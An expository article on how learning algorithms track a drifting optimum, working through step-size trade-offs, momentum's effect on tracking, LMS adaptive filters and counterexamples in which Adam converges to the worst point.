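# When learning algorithms fail to follow a changing environment: divergence, bad convergence and stability guarantees

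## What changes when the best answer keeps moving

A learning algorithm is a rule for adjusting numbers, called parameters and written θ, in response to data. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) gives the simple example of a spam filter. Each email is represented as a list of zeros and ones that records which dictionary words appear in it. θ holds one weight per word, and the sign of the weighted sum determines whether the email is classified as valid or spam. When an email arrives with its correct label, the algorithm adjusts the weights slightly. Much of the classical theory of such algorithms concerns whether, and how fast, the weights settle on the best available values. But spammers change their wording, which changes the best values.

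A learner that keeps updating as the best answer moves may follow it closely enough to stay useful. It may also diverge, oscillate, stop responding, or settle on a bad answer. Engineers and researchers have seen these failures in aircraft controllers, neural networks and chatbots, and the simplest of them can be explained with one line of arithmetic.

### Descending towards a fixed target

A loss is a function that measures how badly each setting θ performs. For the spam filter, it could be the squared difference between prediction and true label, averaged over messages. The setting with the lowest loss is θ*. The gradient is the slope of the loss at the current θ, and it points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. Gradient descent moves θ in the opposite direction by η times the gradient, where η is the step size (also called the learning rate). The learner converges if θ gets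 as close as one likes to a single point and stays that close.

Take one parameter and the loss ½μ(θ − θ*)², a parabola whose curvature μ measures how steeply its sides rise. The gradient is μ(θ − θ*), so the update is

θ ← θ − ημ(θ − θ*).

Subtracting θ* from both sides gives the rule for the error:

(θ − θ*) ← (1 − ημ)(θ − θ*).

Every step multiplies the error by the same number, 1 − ημ. Starting from an error of 8:

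| ημ | Multiplier | Successive errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 8, 4, 2, 1 | shrinks from one side |
| 1 | 0 | 8, 0, 0, 0 | arrives in one step |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 8, −4, 2, −1 | overshoots, but shrinks |
| 2 | −1 | 8, −8, 8, −8 | swings for ever |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 8, −12, 18, −27 | explodes |

The error therefore shrinks when ημ is between 0 and 2. Above 2, it grows without limit because the steps are too long for the curvature, even though each one goes in the right direction.

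With many parameters, the curvature differs from one direction to another. *On the Provable Suboptimality of Momentum SGD in Nonstationary Stochastic Optimization* (Sahu, Hogan and Wells, 2026) makes two standard assumptions: strong convexity, which means that the curvature is at least μ in every direction, and smoothness, which means that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. On a bowl-shaped quadratic loss, the steepest direction limits the step size η to less than 2/L. If L is 100 and μ is 1, η must be under 0.02, and the error in the shallowest direction then falls by less than 2 per cent a step.

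A filter that updates on one email at a time also faces noise, because the gradient for that email equals the true gradient plus a random error of typical size σ. With a constant step size, the learner never quite settles, since each update adds new noise while the pull towards θ* removes some of the old. The two effects balance when the mean squared error V satisfies V = (1 − ημ)²V + η²σ², which gives V = ησ²/(μ(2 − ημ)). Khodadadian (2026) obtains the same expression for a closely related update in *Stochastic Tracking of Drifting Affine Fixed Points*. Smaller steps reduce this error, so the obvious remedy is to shrink the steps as learning goes on.

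Robbins and Monro (1951), in *A Stochastic Approximation Method*, showed how fast the steps may shrink. An experimenter wants to find the input level at which the average response equals a chosen value, such as the dose to which a given fraction of subjects respond, but can observe only noisy individual responses. After each observation, the experimenter shifts the level in proportion to the difference between the response and the chosen value. They proved that the mean squared distance from the right level goes to zero if the nth shift is scaled by a factor of about 1/n. These factors add up to infinity, so the procedure can reach the answer from any starting point, and their squares have a finite sum, which limits the accumulated noise. Noisy gradient descent is the case in which the response is the slope of the loss and the chosen value is zero.

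When a learner estimates an average with step size 1/n, its estimate is the ordinary mean, which weights all observations equally, regardless of age. This is ideal for a fixed quantity, but it makes the learner slow to follow one that changes. If the quantity jumps to a new value after 1,000 readings, the running mean takes another 1,000 readings to get halfway there, while a learner with a constant step size of 0.1 gets past halfway in seven.

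### Letting the target move

The classical results assume stationarity. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) states this assumption in its usual form, that the process generating the data stays the same through training, testing and deployment. In a non-stationary environment, that process or the loss changes over time. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, write a change in the process as P_t(X, y) ≠ P_{t+w}(X, y), meaning that the joint probability of inputs X and labels y differs between time t and a later time t + w.

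In a changing environment, each moment has its own loss and its own best setting, θ*_t. Sahu and colleagues therefore replace the goal of convergence with tracking, in which the learner tries to keep its tracking error, the distance between its setting θ_t and θ*_t, as small as it can. Drift is the movement of θ* from one step to the next, and Δ is its size.

Data can change without any drift in this sense. Khan and Sadaoui distinguish changes in the inputs alone from changes in the relation between inputs and labels. Their example of the first is a weather model trained on autumn data that starts to receive winter data, while the relation between measurements and weather stays the same. If the model can represent that relation exactly, the same θ* is best in both seasons, but if the model is a straight line fitted to a curve, the best line may be different in winter. When a new strain of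 an illness changes what a set of symptoms indicates, the relation changes, and θ* usually changes too.

Tracking can also be useful when the world does not change. In *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments*, Sutton, Koop and Silver give a small stationary problem on which a tracking learner does better than any converging one, and report the same effect in a program that learns to play Go.

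How the target moves matters as well as how far. *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (2025) illustrates the patterns with fraud detection. Drift is sudden when a policy change sets off new kinds of fraud overnight, gradual when fraudsters adapt their techniques over months, and recurring when the same patterns return every Black Friday. Khan and Sadaoui also distinguish gradual drift, in which old and new patterns coexist while the new one takes over, from incremental drift, which passes through intermediate patterns, though not everyone makes this distinction.

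Khodadadian distinguishes a sudden jump from a gradual shift by summing the squares of the target's moves. A shift of 10 in a single jump gives a sum of 100, while the same shift in 100 equal steps gives a sum of 1. This sum enters Khodadadian's upper bound on accumulated squared tracking error because a jump leaves the learner with one large error to correct, and squaring gives large errors disproportionate weight.

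### Who moves it

Drift is external if the world causes it, as with seasons, new laws and machine wear, and self-caused if the learner's own outputs do. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives an example of self-caused drift in which a lender uses a model to predict who will default and charges higher interest to those who look risky. The higher interest makes default more likely. A model that predicted less risk would have led to cheaper loans and different repayment records from the same people. *Performative Prediction* (2020) lists further cases, including traffic forecasts that redirect traffic and recommendations that shape the tastes they are meant to match. It describes routine retraining as a "cat and mouse game of chasing a moving target".

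When drift is external, the learner doesn't affect the path of θ*, so tracking better means staying closer to it. If the learner causes the drift, however, each correction may move θ* again. Retraining can still converge to a performatively stable point, where the model is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces.

Most real systems probably face both external and self-caused drift. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) models the data at each round as a mixture, with weight α on a source that ignores the learner and 1 − α on one that responds to it, so the drift is wholly external at α = 1 and wholly self-caused at α = 0. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020) described the mixed case as the most representative of many real applications, while the clear majority of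 experiments in the field assumed purely external change.

Other learners are a common source of mixed drift. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) points out that guarantees derived for a single learner no longer hold when the agents around it also adapt. Its example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Against an opponent who defects at random three-quarters of the time, the best reply is always to defect. If the opponent then switches to copying the learner's previous move, constant defection keeps both players defecting, and both do worse than if they cooperated. A learner that still models its opponent as random has no basis for predicting that cooperation would now bring higher rewards.

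### Four ways to fail

Running away, or divergence, means that the parameters or the tracking error grow without bound, as in microphone feedback, where each pass through the amplifier makes the howl louder. In the one-parameter example, divergence occurs when ημ exceeds 2. The tracking error can also diverge while the parameters stay fixed, if the learner has stopped and θ* keeps moving in one direction.

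An oscillating learner repeatedly overshoots in one direction and then the other, without settling or diverging. When the step size makes ημ exactly 2, the swings stay the same size. A target that responds to the learner can cause oscillation even at moderate step sizes. For example, a navigation app sends drivers to an empty road, they fill it, and the next update sends them back.

A learner that no longer adapts hardly changes when it receives new data, like a commuter who takes the same route years after a faster road has opened. Step sizes that shrink as 1/n cause this by design. Neural networks can also stop adapting even when their step size doesn't shrink, because they gradually lose the ability to learn.

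An algorithm settles on a bad point when it converges to a setting whose loss is well above the best available. A diner does the same by trying two restaurants, preferring one, and never finding out that the third is better. This looks like the commuter's problem but has a different cause. The commuter's route was right until the world changed, while the diner's way of choosing leads to the wrong restaurant and would lead back there after a week away.

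### Keeping score by regret

Tracking error requires a θ* to measure from, and in practice nobody can observe it. Regret uses accumulated loss. Write f_t for the loss function at round t, which the learner discovers only after choosing θ_t. Over T rounds,

static regret = Σ f_t(θ_t) − min_θ Σ f_t(θ),

the learner's total loss minus that of the best single fixed setting chosen in hindsight. Hazan defines the regret of an algorithm as the worst case over all permitted sequences of losses, including sequences that an adversary picks. The aim is regret that grows more slowly than T. If it grows as √T, the total after 10,000 rounds is of the order of 100, or 0.01 a round, and on average the learner does about as well as the best fixed setting.

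Low static regret may mean little when the best setting moves. Suppose the best setting alternates between +1 and −1, and the loss is the squared distance from it. The best fixed choice is 0, which loses 1 every round. A learner that stays at 0 has zero static regret but is never right. One that copies the previous round's best setting is always 2 away, so it loses 4 a round and has a regret of 3T over T rounds. One that has learned the alternation loses nothing and has a regret of −T. Low static regret therefore shows good tracking only where some fixed setting would have done well throughout, which is why theorists also use dynamic regret, which compares the learner with a sequence that may change every round.

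### Poor solutions and unsafe ones

All of these measures compare the learner with its own objective, which may not include harm. Tomashevskiy's (2026) survey, *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, treats safety as a separate condition. The learner maximises its expected reward while keeping its expected cumulative cost at or below a threshold d. A solution is poor if its loss is high, but it is unsafe if it causes harm or breaks the limit, whatever its loss. For example, a spam filter that lets through a few extra advertisements is poor, while one that catches nearly all spam but occasionally deletes a letter from a hospital is unsafe, even though its average loss may be excellent.

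Whether a system converges does not determine whether it does harm. The lender's model could converge and predict defaults very accurately on data that its own high quotes helped to produce, yet still harm borrowers, because the prediction loss does not include that harm. A heating controller that swings half a degree either side of its setting never converges, but it harms no one. Sometimes failure to converge in time does cause harm. Tomashevskiy gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that crashes because its control system takes too long to adjust to unfamiliar conditions, however well it might eventually have driven.

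If θ* drifts across the safety limit, a learner that tracks it will cross the limit too, and better tracking makes it cross sooner. The limit itself may also need revision. Tomashevskiy observes that designers can usually write constraints for the initial conditions but often do not know which constraints later conditions will require, and that a constraint that was adequate at first can become unsafe after the environment changes.

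## Gradient descent on a steadily drifting target

Gradient descent with a constant step size can keep up with a target that moves at a steady speed, but only from some distance behind. Take the parabola with curvature μ again, leave out the noise, and let θ* move up by v at every step. Call the gap θ* − θ the lag. Each update removes a fraction ημ of the lag, and the target's next move adds v:

lag ← (1 − ημ) × lag + v.

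The lag stops changing when the two effects cancel, which happens when ημ × lag = v. Hence

steady lag = v/(ημ).

With v = 0.01, η = 0.1 and μ = 1, the steady lag is 0.1. A learner that starts on the target falls behind by 0.01, then 0.019, then 0.027, and reaches 90 per cent of its final lag after 22 steps. From then on it moves almost as fast as the target and stays about ten steps behind, however far the target travels. The lag also keeps the learner moving, because the gradient is zero at θ* and a learner exactly on the target would stay put.

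With many parameters, the lag in each direction depends on the curvature in that direction. In the earlier example with L = 100 and μ = 1, where η must be under 0.02, the learner trails the target by more than 50 steps of drift in the shallowest direction. An error of a given size adds less loss in a shallow direction, but the lag there is so much larger that the extra loss is still greater. The extra loss is ½μ times the squared lag, or v²/(2η²μ), which rises as μ falls.

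The step size 1/t, which guarantees convergence on a fixed target, fails here. When μ = 1, it makes θ the running mean of all the target's past positions. If the target has moved steadily from 0 to vt, that mean is about vt/2, so the lag is also about vt/2. At v = 0.01, the lag is about 5 after 1,000 steps and 50 after 10,000. θ keeps moving, but at half the target's speed, so the tracking error diverges.

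Shrinking the step size more slowly only delays this. With steps of 1/√t, the lag grows roughly as v√t and reaches 1 after 10,000 steps. Any step size that shrinks to zero lets the lag grow without bound if the target keeps moving in one direction. If the lag stayed below some bound B, each update would move θ by at most ημB. Once η was small enough, that would be less than the distance v the target moves each step, so the lag would eventually exceed B.

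### Choosing a step size under noise

A larger η shortens the lag but lets in more noise. For a target moving in a straight line, the long-run mean squared tracking error is the squared lag plus the variance that a constant step size produces on a fixed target:

v²/(η²μ²) + ησ²/(μ(2 − ημ)).

Sahu and colleagues proved a bound of the same shape for a much wider class of problems. The loss need not be quadratic, only strongly convex and smooth, and the target may move in any direction, provided that its mean squared move is at most Δ² and the mean squared gradient noise at most σ². If η is no larger than μ/L², the mean squared tracking error after t steps is at most about

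(1 − ημ/2)^t × (initial error)² + 4Δ²/(η²μ²) + σ²η/μ.

The first term fades, but the drift and noise terms remain for as long as the learner runs, and no constant η makes both small. Their sum is lowest at η = (8Δ²/(μσ²))^(1/3), if that value lies within the permitted range. For Δ = 0.01 and σ = μ = 1, the best step size is about 0.093 and the floor on the squared error is about 0.14, which corresponds to a typical distance of 0.37, or 37 steps of drift.

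These figures hold only up to constants because the bound must cover every permitted pattern of drift. With one parameter and L = 1, exact figures can be calculated for two patterns. In the first, the target moves 0.01 in the same direction at every step. In the second, the target follows a random walk, moving 0.01 up or down with equal probability at each step, so many of its moves cancel.

| η | Bound on squared error | Straight line, exact | Random walk, exact |
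|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.01 | 1.01 | 0.010 |
| 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.066 | 0.027 |
| 0.093 | 0.14 | 0.060 | 0.049 |
| 0.2 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Both targets have the same Δ, yet the best step size is about 0.07 for the straight line and 0.01 for the random walk. Knowing only how far the target moves per step is therefore not enough to choose η well. If the drift may be persistent, erring toward a larger η is safer, because the drift term grows as 1/η² as η shrinks, while the noise term grows only in proportion to η.

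Shrinking the step size η can still help if it shrinks towards its best value rather than zero. Sahu and colleagues give a schedule that starts at 1/(2L) and moves η halfway to its best value at each stage. In the example above, the step sizes would be 0.5, 0.30, 0.19 and 0.14. The larger early steps remove the initial error quickly, and the smaller later ones add less noise.

A second version of their bound, which holds with high probability, gives less weight to older drift. With ημ = 0.1, a jump 100 steps ago has about 0.6 per cent of its original weight. One burst of drift therefore has little lasting effect, whereas a bound that used a single worst-case Δ would treat the burst as if it happened at every step.

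### Momentum

Training methods for neural networks commonly add momentum, which carries part of each move over into the next. In the heavy-ball version, due to the mathematician Boris Polyak, the update is

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − η × gradient + β(θ_t − θ_{t−1}),

where β lies between 0 and 1 and is often 0.9. On a fixed target this can speed up progress along shallow directions and smooth out erratic gradients. On a moving one, the older gradients point to where the target used to be. Sahu and colleagues argue that momentum therefore worsens tracking, and that the penalty grows without limit as β approaches 1.

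Straight-line drift without noise gives a simple test of this claim. Once the learner has settled into following the target, every move has length v. Momentum supplies βv of it, so the gradient has to supply only (1 − β)v, and

steady lag = (1 − β)v/(ημ).

With β = 0.9 and the earlier values, heavy-ball momentum has a lag of 0.01, compared with 0.1 for plain gradient descent at the same η. The old gradients are out of date, but they still push in the right direction because the target keeps moving the same way.

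The gain from momentum comes from longer steps. Each gradient moves θ by η times its value at first, by βη times its value on the next step, by β²η times on the one after, and so on. These add up to an effective step size of η/(1 − β), which is ten times η at β = 0.9. Kun Yuan, Bicheng Ying and Ali Sayed showed in 2016 that with small steps, momentum is essentially equivalent to plain gradient descent with a rescaled step size. The noise therefore grows too. On the parabola with small ημ, the variance under momentum is close to ησ²/(2μ(1 − β)), the same as for plain gradient descent at the effective step size.

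In the straight-line case, the true lag is smaller with momentum than with plain gradient descent, and the upper bound in the proof that momentum is worse does not contradict this. The bound's noise term contains the factor 1/(1 − β), and its initial-error term contains 1/(1 − β)². The drift term, 192(2 + β)²Δ²/(η²μ²), has no factor that grows without limit as β approaches 1. Its constants are larger than those for plain gradient descent, but a larger upper bound is not evidence of a larger error.

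The drift penalty comes from the proof's condition on the step size, η ≤ μ(1 − β)²/(4L²). With μ = L = 1 and β = 0.9, this caps η at 0.0025 and the effective step size at 0.025. The straight-line lag is then at least 0.4, four times that of plain gradient descent at η = 0.1, and with η at the cap, the lag grows as 1/(1 − β) as β approaches 1. The cap is stricter than stability requires on a quadratic loss, where heavy-ball momentum is stable for any η below 2(1 + β)/L, which is 3.8 here. Stability can require a smaller η when the curvature varies, but Sahu and colleagues describe the cap as conservative and do not enforce it in their main experiments.

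Their lower bound depends on a similar cap. It is a minimax result, so it gives the dynamic regret that even the best-tuned method in a class must incur on the worst sequence of problems. The class consists of momentum methods with a fixed η of at most a constant times (1 − β)²/L. One part of the bound comes from noisy gradients, and the other comes from the inertia window, the paper's term for the period after a change during which the learner is still far from the new target.

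The proof constructs the window by placing the target at +a, moving it to −a, and continuing to switch between the two. After a switch, heavy-ball momentum needs about (1 − β)/(ημ) steps to halve its error. For a fixed η, this time falls as β rises. But if η must shrink in proportion to (1 − β)², the time is at least on the order of L/(μ(1 − β)), or roughly 1,000 steps when L/μ is 100 and β is 0.9. Plain gradient descent with η near 1/L needs on the order of 100 steps. If the target switches about once per window, the momentum learner never catches up, and its excess loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

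The paper's abstract calls this an information-theoretic barrier, but that is misleading for the inertia part. The appendix states that "the learner may instantly know the new function" and that the delay comes from the algorithm under its stability limit. The theorem therefore shows that momentum hurts tracking when the step size η is capped, but leaves open how momentum affects tracking when η can be larger.

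### What the momentum experiments measured

Sahu and colleagues also compared the methods in simulation. Their main test used a quadratic loss with 100 parameters and μ = L = 1. The target moved 0.01 per step, and the gradient for each parameter carried noise with a variance between 0.1 and 0.8. They measured the squared tracking error after 5,000 steps and averaged it over 20 runs. At η = 0.1, β = 0.99 and the highest noise, the error was 401 for heavy-ball momentum, 38 for Nesterov's method, which applies the momentum before measuring the gradient, and 4.1 for plain gradient descent. At η = 0.01, β = 0.5 and the lowest noise, heavy-ball momentum had a lower error than plain gradient descent, 0.34 against 1.04.

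The paper attributes the large losses to lag caused by inertia. The formulas for the quadratic case point to noise instead. In the run with an error of 401, they predict a noise contribution of about 410 and a squared lag of about one millionth. They also predict that settings with the same effective step size should give nearly the same error, and the results bear this out:

| η | β | Effective step size | Error, noise variance 0.1 | Error, noise variance 0.8 |
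|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 (plain) | 0.1 | 0.53 | 4.11 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 4.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 3.90 |

In these runs, momentum hurt when the effective step size was already too large and helped when η was too small. The comparison used the same η for every method rather than tuning it for each, so the momentum runs took much longer steps.

The paper's reported error also doesn't match its description of how the target moved. The paper describes a random walk, for which plain gradient descent at η = 0.01 and the lowest noise should have a squared error of about 0.055. The reported error of 1.04 fits a target that keeps moving in one direction, for which the formula gives 1.05. In a further experiment with a heavier-tailed random walk, the error was 0.056, as expected, and plain gradient descent did best at every setting. Step size explains this result too. With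 100 noisy parameters, the best η for such a walk is about 0.003 or less, so every η in the experiment was already too large, and momentum increased the effective step size further.

Momentum also did worse in tests on other models. In a linear regression whose steepest direction was 1,000 times as curved as its shallowest, the tracking error was 0.17 for plain gradient descent and 0.90 for heavy-ball momentum. In a classification task with equally uneven inputs, accuracy was 92 per cent for plain gradient descent and 76 per cent for momentum. Momentum was also worse on a small neural network. All these runs used β = 0.9 and the same η for both methods. They show that adding momentum without reducing η can worsen results, but they don't show how much of the harm comes from inertia and how much from an effective step ten times as long.

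Inertia does have a cost of its own when the target changes direction. Compare plain gradient descent at η = 0.1 with heavy-ball momentum at η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, which has the same effective step size, on a noiseless parabola with μ = 1. Ten steps after a sudden jump, plain gradient descent has 35 per cent of the gap left and momentum 62 per cent. Momentum then overshoots, and about 35 steps after the jump it is on the far side of the target by 15 per cent of the original gap. If the target swings smoothly back and forth, the result depends on how fast it swings:

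| Target | Plain, η = 0.01 | Plain, η = 0.1 | Heavy-ball, η = 0.01, β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, 0.01 per step | lag 1.0 | lag 0.1 | lag 0.1 |
| One full swing every 700 steps | error 67% of swing | 9% | 9% |
| One full swing every 70 steps | 100% | 68% | 127% |

Momentum and plain gradient descent with the same effective step size are indistinguishable when the target swings slowly. When it swings quickly, with a period of 70 steps, the momentum learner does worse than a learner that never moves, because it is still moving in one direction after the target has turned back. This learner also oscillates with a period close to 70 steps after a disturbance, so the target's swings amplify the learner's oscillation.

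So the penalty depends on the step size and the target's path. It appears if a stability limit forces the effective step size well below its best value, if momentum raises an effective step size that was already too large, or if the target changes direction before the old gradients have faded. Sahu and colleagues recommend clearing the stored momentum after an abrupt change to remove the stale gradients. In a follow-up, *Adapt or Forget*, Sahu, Hogan and colleagues (2026) study Adam, a widely used optimiser that also averages past gradients. They likewise find that averaging can help when noise dominates and hurt when drift does.

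### Adaptive filters

Signal-processing engineers faced the same trade-off long before neural networks made momentum popular. An adaptive filter predicts a signal as a weighted sum of recent inputs and adjusts the weights after every sample. In noise cancellation, for example, it estimates the noise reaching a microphone so that a device can subtract it. The right weights change when someone moves or opens a door. The standard method, least mean squares (LMS), adds η × prediction error × input to each weight. This is gradient descent on the squared error of the latest sample, up to a constant factor in η. Research on how well LMS tracks a changing signal goes back at least to a 1976 paper by Bernard Widrow and colleagues.

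*Dynamic variable step size LMS adaptation algorithms* (2024) describes choosing a constant step size η as a compromise between responding quickly to change and being accurate when nothing changes. Much of the theory assumes that the best weights follow a random walk. *Tracking Performance of Online Stochastic Learners* (2020) uses this model to derive the tracking error of LMS and several related algorithms.

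Momentum LMS adds the heavy-ball term. Earlier theory mostly assumed a fixed system with stationary inputs. *Momentum LMS Theory beyond Stationarity* (Jin, Zheng and Guo, 2026) drops that assumption. Its method divides each step by the squared size of the input plus a small constant, so that large inputs do not cause huge updates. Once the initial error has faded, the bound on the tracking error is of the order of Δ/η + σ if the drift and noise are bounded. If both also average out to zero over time, the bound improves to the order of Δ/√η + σ√η. The squared drift terms are Δ²/η² in the first case and Δ²/η in the second, the same difference as between straight-line drift and a random walk.

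These tracking bounds require inputs that keep varying in every direction. If a word never appears in a spam filter's inputs, the filter gets no information about the best weight for that word and can't follow it as it drifts. The filter's predictions don't suffer while the word stays absent, so Jin and colleagues can drop this condition by bounding prediction error instead. If the inputs are bounded and the weights are kept within a known range, the average squared prediction error exceeds the unavoidable noise by at most the order of ησ² + β/η + βσ + ξ/η, where ξ is the average drift per step. This bound gets worse as β rises, so it gives no theoretical reason to expect momentum to help.

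The tracking theorems also assume small momentum, with β at most a constant multiple of η. As η shrinks, so does β, and the effective step size approaches η. Sahu and colleagues found the largest penalties at β = 0.99, which this assumption rules out, so their results do not contradict the theorems.

Jin and colleagues found in their experiments that momentum helped slightly. In a simulation where six weights jumped every 100 steps, momentum LMS with η = 0.1 and β = 0.099 recovered fastest and had the lowest tracking error of the four methods tested. However, its effective step size was about 11 per cent larger than that of ordinary LMS, which used the same η, so ordinary LMS with a slightly larger η might have done as well. On 30 recordings of speech in airport noise, momentum LMS improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 7.91 decibels at the noisiest of three levels and 5.79 at the quietest,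 compared with 7.86 and 5.69 for ordinary LMS. These differences between the methods are small compared with the variation between recordings, which had standard deviations of 1.5 to 9 decibels.

Jin and colleagues also varied β while filtering speech as loud as the background noise. As β rose from zero, the output first improved and then deteriorated. They conclude that moderate momentum speeds up adaptation and too much impairs tracking. However, raising η alone from too small a value could produce the same rise and fall in output quality.

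## Adam settling on the worst available point

Momentum averages past gradients but applies the same step size to every parameter. Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) also averages the squares of past gradients and uses that average to give each parameter its own step size. Adam and its close variant AdamW became the default optimisers for training large neural networks, including the language models GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3.

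Kingma and Ba recommended Adam for changing objectives, among others, but their proof that its average static regret goes to zero on convex losses contained an error. On a repeating sequence of three linear losses, Adam can move to the worst point in its permitted range and stay there.

### How Adam sets its steps

For each parameter, Adam keeps two running averages. If g is the latest gradient, the update is

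m ← β1 m + (1 − β1) g

v ← β2 v + (1 − β2) g²

θ ← θ − η m/√v.

The settings β1 and β2 lie between 0 and 1, and an average with setting β covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) gradients. With the defaults of β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.999, m covers about ten gradients and v about a thousand. Practical versions also add a small constant ε to √v to avoid division by zero, and correct both averages for having started at zero.

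Because Adam divides m by √v, the overall scale of the gradients hardly matters. If every gradient becomes 100 times larger, so do m and √v, and the step stays the same. If the gradients keep the same size and sign, m/√v has magnitude 1 and θ moves by η at each step. If they keep changing sign, m is close to zero and θ barely moves.

AdaGrad, an earlier method, divides the step size η by √v, where v is the sum of all past squared gradients. Because this sum never decreases, the effective step size η/√v can never grow. Adam uses a running average instead, so its effective step size can grow again when gradients become smaller, which is useful if the data change but also makes the failure possible.

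### Three slopes that mislead it

*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019; first presented in 2018) restricts a single parameter θ to the interval from −1 to 1. If an update would carry θ outside the interval, the learner moves it back to the nearer end. The loss is Cθ in the first round and −θ in each of the next two, and then the cycle repeats. The losses over one cycle add up to (C − 2)θ, which is lowest at θ = −1 and highest at θ = +1 when C is above 2.

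Take C = 3, β1 = 0 and β2 = 0.1. With β1 at zero, m is simply the latest slope. After a few cycles v repeats as well, and the steps, in units of η, are:

| Slope | v | √v | Adam's step | Plain gradient descent's step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.21 | 2.86 | −1.05 | −3 |
| −1 | 1.72 | 1.31 | +0.76 | +1 |
| −1 | 1.07 | 1.04 | +0.97 | +1 |
| Whole cycle | | | +0.68 | −1 |

Plain gradient descent moves towards −1, as it should, because the slope of 3 outweighs the two small slopes combined. Adam moves towards +1 because it includes the slope of 3 in v before dividing, which shrinks the step for that slope. By the next round v has mostly dropped back, so the two small slopes get nearly their full effect and together move θ further than the large one does.

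With a constant η of 0.01, Adam starts at the best point, −1, and crosses the whole interval in about 880 rounds. Near +1, θ drops slightly after each large slope and recovers within the cycle. If η shrinks as 1/√t, these drops fade and θ converges to +1. The learner's loss there is 1 per three-round cycle, compared with −1 for a learner fixed at −1, so regret grows by 2 per cycle and average regret per round tends to 2/3. For general C, this average is (2C − 4)/3. Monitoring for exploding or oscillating parameters would not reveal the failure.

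Adam can still fail this way with a longer memory. For any fixed β1 and β2 with β1 < √β2, Reddi and colleagues construct a longer cycle, with one slope of C followed by C − 1 slopes of −1, on which Adam again ends at +1. C has to be large enough for most of the big slope's contribution to v to decay before the cycle ends. At β2 = 0.999, the conditions in their proof require a C of about 42,600, though a smaller one might be enough.

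In a simulation with β1 = 0.9 and β2 = 0.99, the slope was 1,010 once every 101 rounds and −10 otherwise, and Adam converged to +1. It also converged there when the large slope occurred with probability 0.01 in each round.

### The error in the proof, and AMSGrad

Regret proofs of this type use a sum in which each round contributes the squared distance between θ and the best fixed setting, multiplied by Γ, the change in √v/η since the previous round. If Γ is never negative, the proof can replace every squared distance with the largest possible one. The changes then add up to the final value of √v/η, which grows only as √T when η shrinks as 1/√t.

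Kingma and Ba assumed in their proof that Γ is never negative. This is true of AdaGrad and of gradient descent with shrinking steps, because their effective step sizes never grow. In the example with C = 3 and constant η, Γ takes the values −1.55/η, −0.28/η and +1.83/η in turn. Putting the largest distance into a negative term makes that term smaller, so the total is no longer an upper bound on the regret. Reddi and colleagues also found problems in two of the supporting lemmas.

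"On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond" repairs Adam with AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v so far. In the example, AMSGrad divides every slope by about 2.86, so the steps are −1.05, +0.35 and +0.35, and θ moves towards −1. The paper proves that, for convex losses with bounded gradients on a bounded set, AMSGrad's static regret grows no faster than about √T if β1 decreases over time. A second repair keeps Adam's update but raises β2 towards 1 as 1 − 1/t, which makes v the plain average of all past squared slopes.

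Both repairs give up some of the ability to adapt that distinguished Adam from AdaGrad. Suppose a parameter's gradients are all of size 1, apart from a single gradient of 100, and β2 is 0.999. The outlier raises √v from 1 to 3.3. After 5,000 more steps, Adam's √v is back to 1.03, but AMSGrad keeps dividing by 3.3 permanently. Its steps are then less than a third as long as Adam's, so it lags much further behind a moving target. AMSGrad did better than Adam in Reddi and colleagues' tests on two standard image-recognition datasets, but those datasets did not change during training.

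### No choice of β1 and β2 is exempt

The 2018 result required β1 < √β2, and its slopes had to grow without limit as the memory lengthened. In July 2026, Heilman and Mohanty removed both restrictions in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*. They proved that for every β1 and β2 in [0, 1), some C between 2 and 3 makes the three-round cycle send Adam to +1. The step sizes need only shrink smoothly to zero while adding up to infinity, as 1/√t does.

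The proof starts from the fact that the slopes don't depend on θ, so the averages m and v follow the cycle of slopes wherever the learner is. Over three rounds, any deviation of m from its repeating pattern shrinks by a factor of β1³, and any deviation of v by β2³, so both settle into a unique cycle.

The next step sets C to exactly 2. The slopes then cancel over a cycle, as do the three values of m, one positive and two negative. If v were constant, the steps would cancel too. But v is highest in the round with the large slope, so the positive m has the largest divisor and θ drifts towards +1. The drift changes continuously with C, so it still points towards +1 when C is slightly above 2, even though −1 is then the best point. The last step is to show that moving θ back into the interval never cancels the drift. Since the step sizes add up to infinity, θ reaches +1.

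The same argument covers several relatives of Adam. AdamW adds a pull towards zero at each step, so Heilman and Mohanty use the interval from −4 to −2, where that pull also points the wrong way. The proof is almost unchanged for NAdam, which gives the latest gradient extra weight in the numerator. Adam fails because its divisor changes, but Muon, a newer optimiser for matrices of parameters, has no v and fails because it discards the size of the gradient. With a single parameter, Muon moves θ by η against the sign of m, whatever the size of m, and the cycle produces one step down and two up.

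Adam can fail even when the slopes don't come in a fixed order. Heilman and Mohanty also draw each slope independently, C with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, and prove that Adam converges to +1 with probability 1. A run of large slopes raises both m and v, so Adam tends to divide by a larger √v when m points more strongly in the right direction. The environment in this version is stationary, and the harm comes entirely from a method of averaging suited to changing environments.

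How much harm the three-round cycle can do depends heavily on β2. Heilman and Mohanty's formulas for the repeating values of m and v give the range of C over which Adam goes the wrong way:

| β1 | β2 | Adam drifts to +1 for C from 2 to about | Average regret, at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 9.9 | 5.2 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2.89 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 2.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 2.00005 | 0.00004 |

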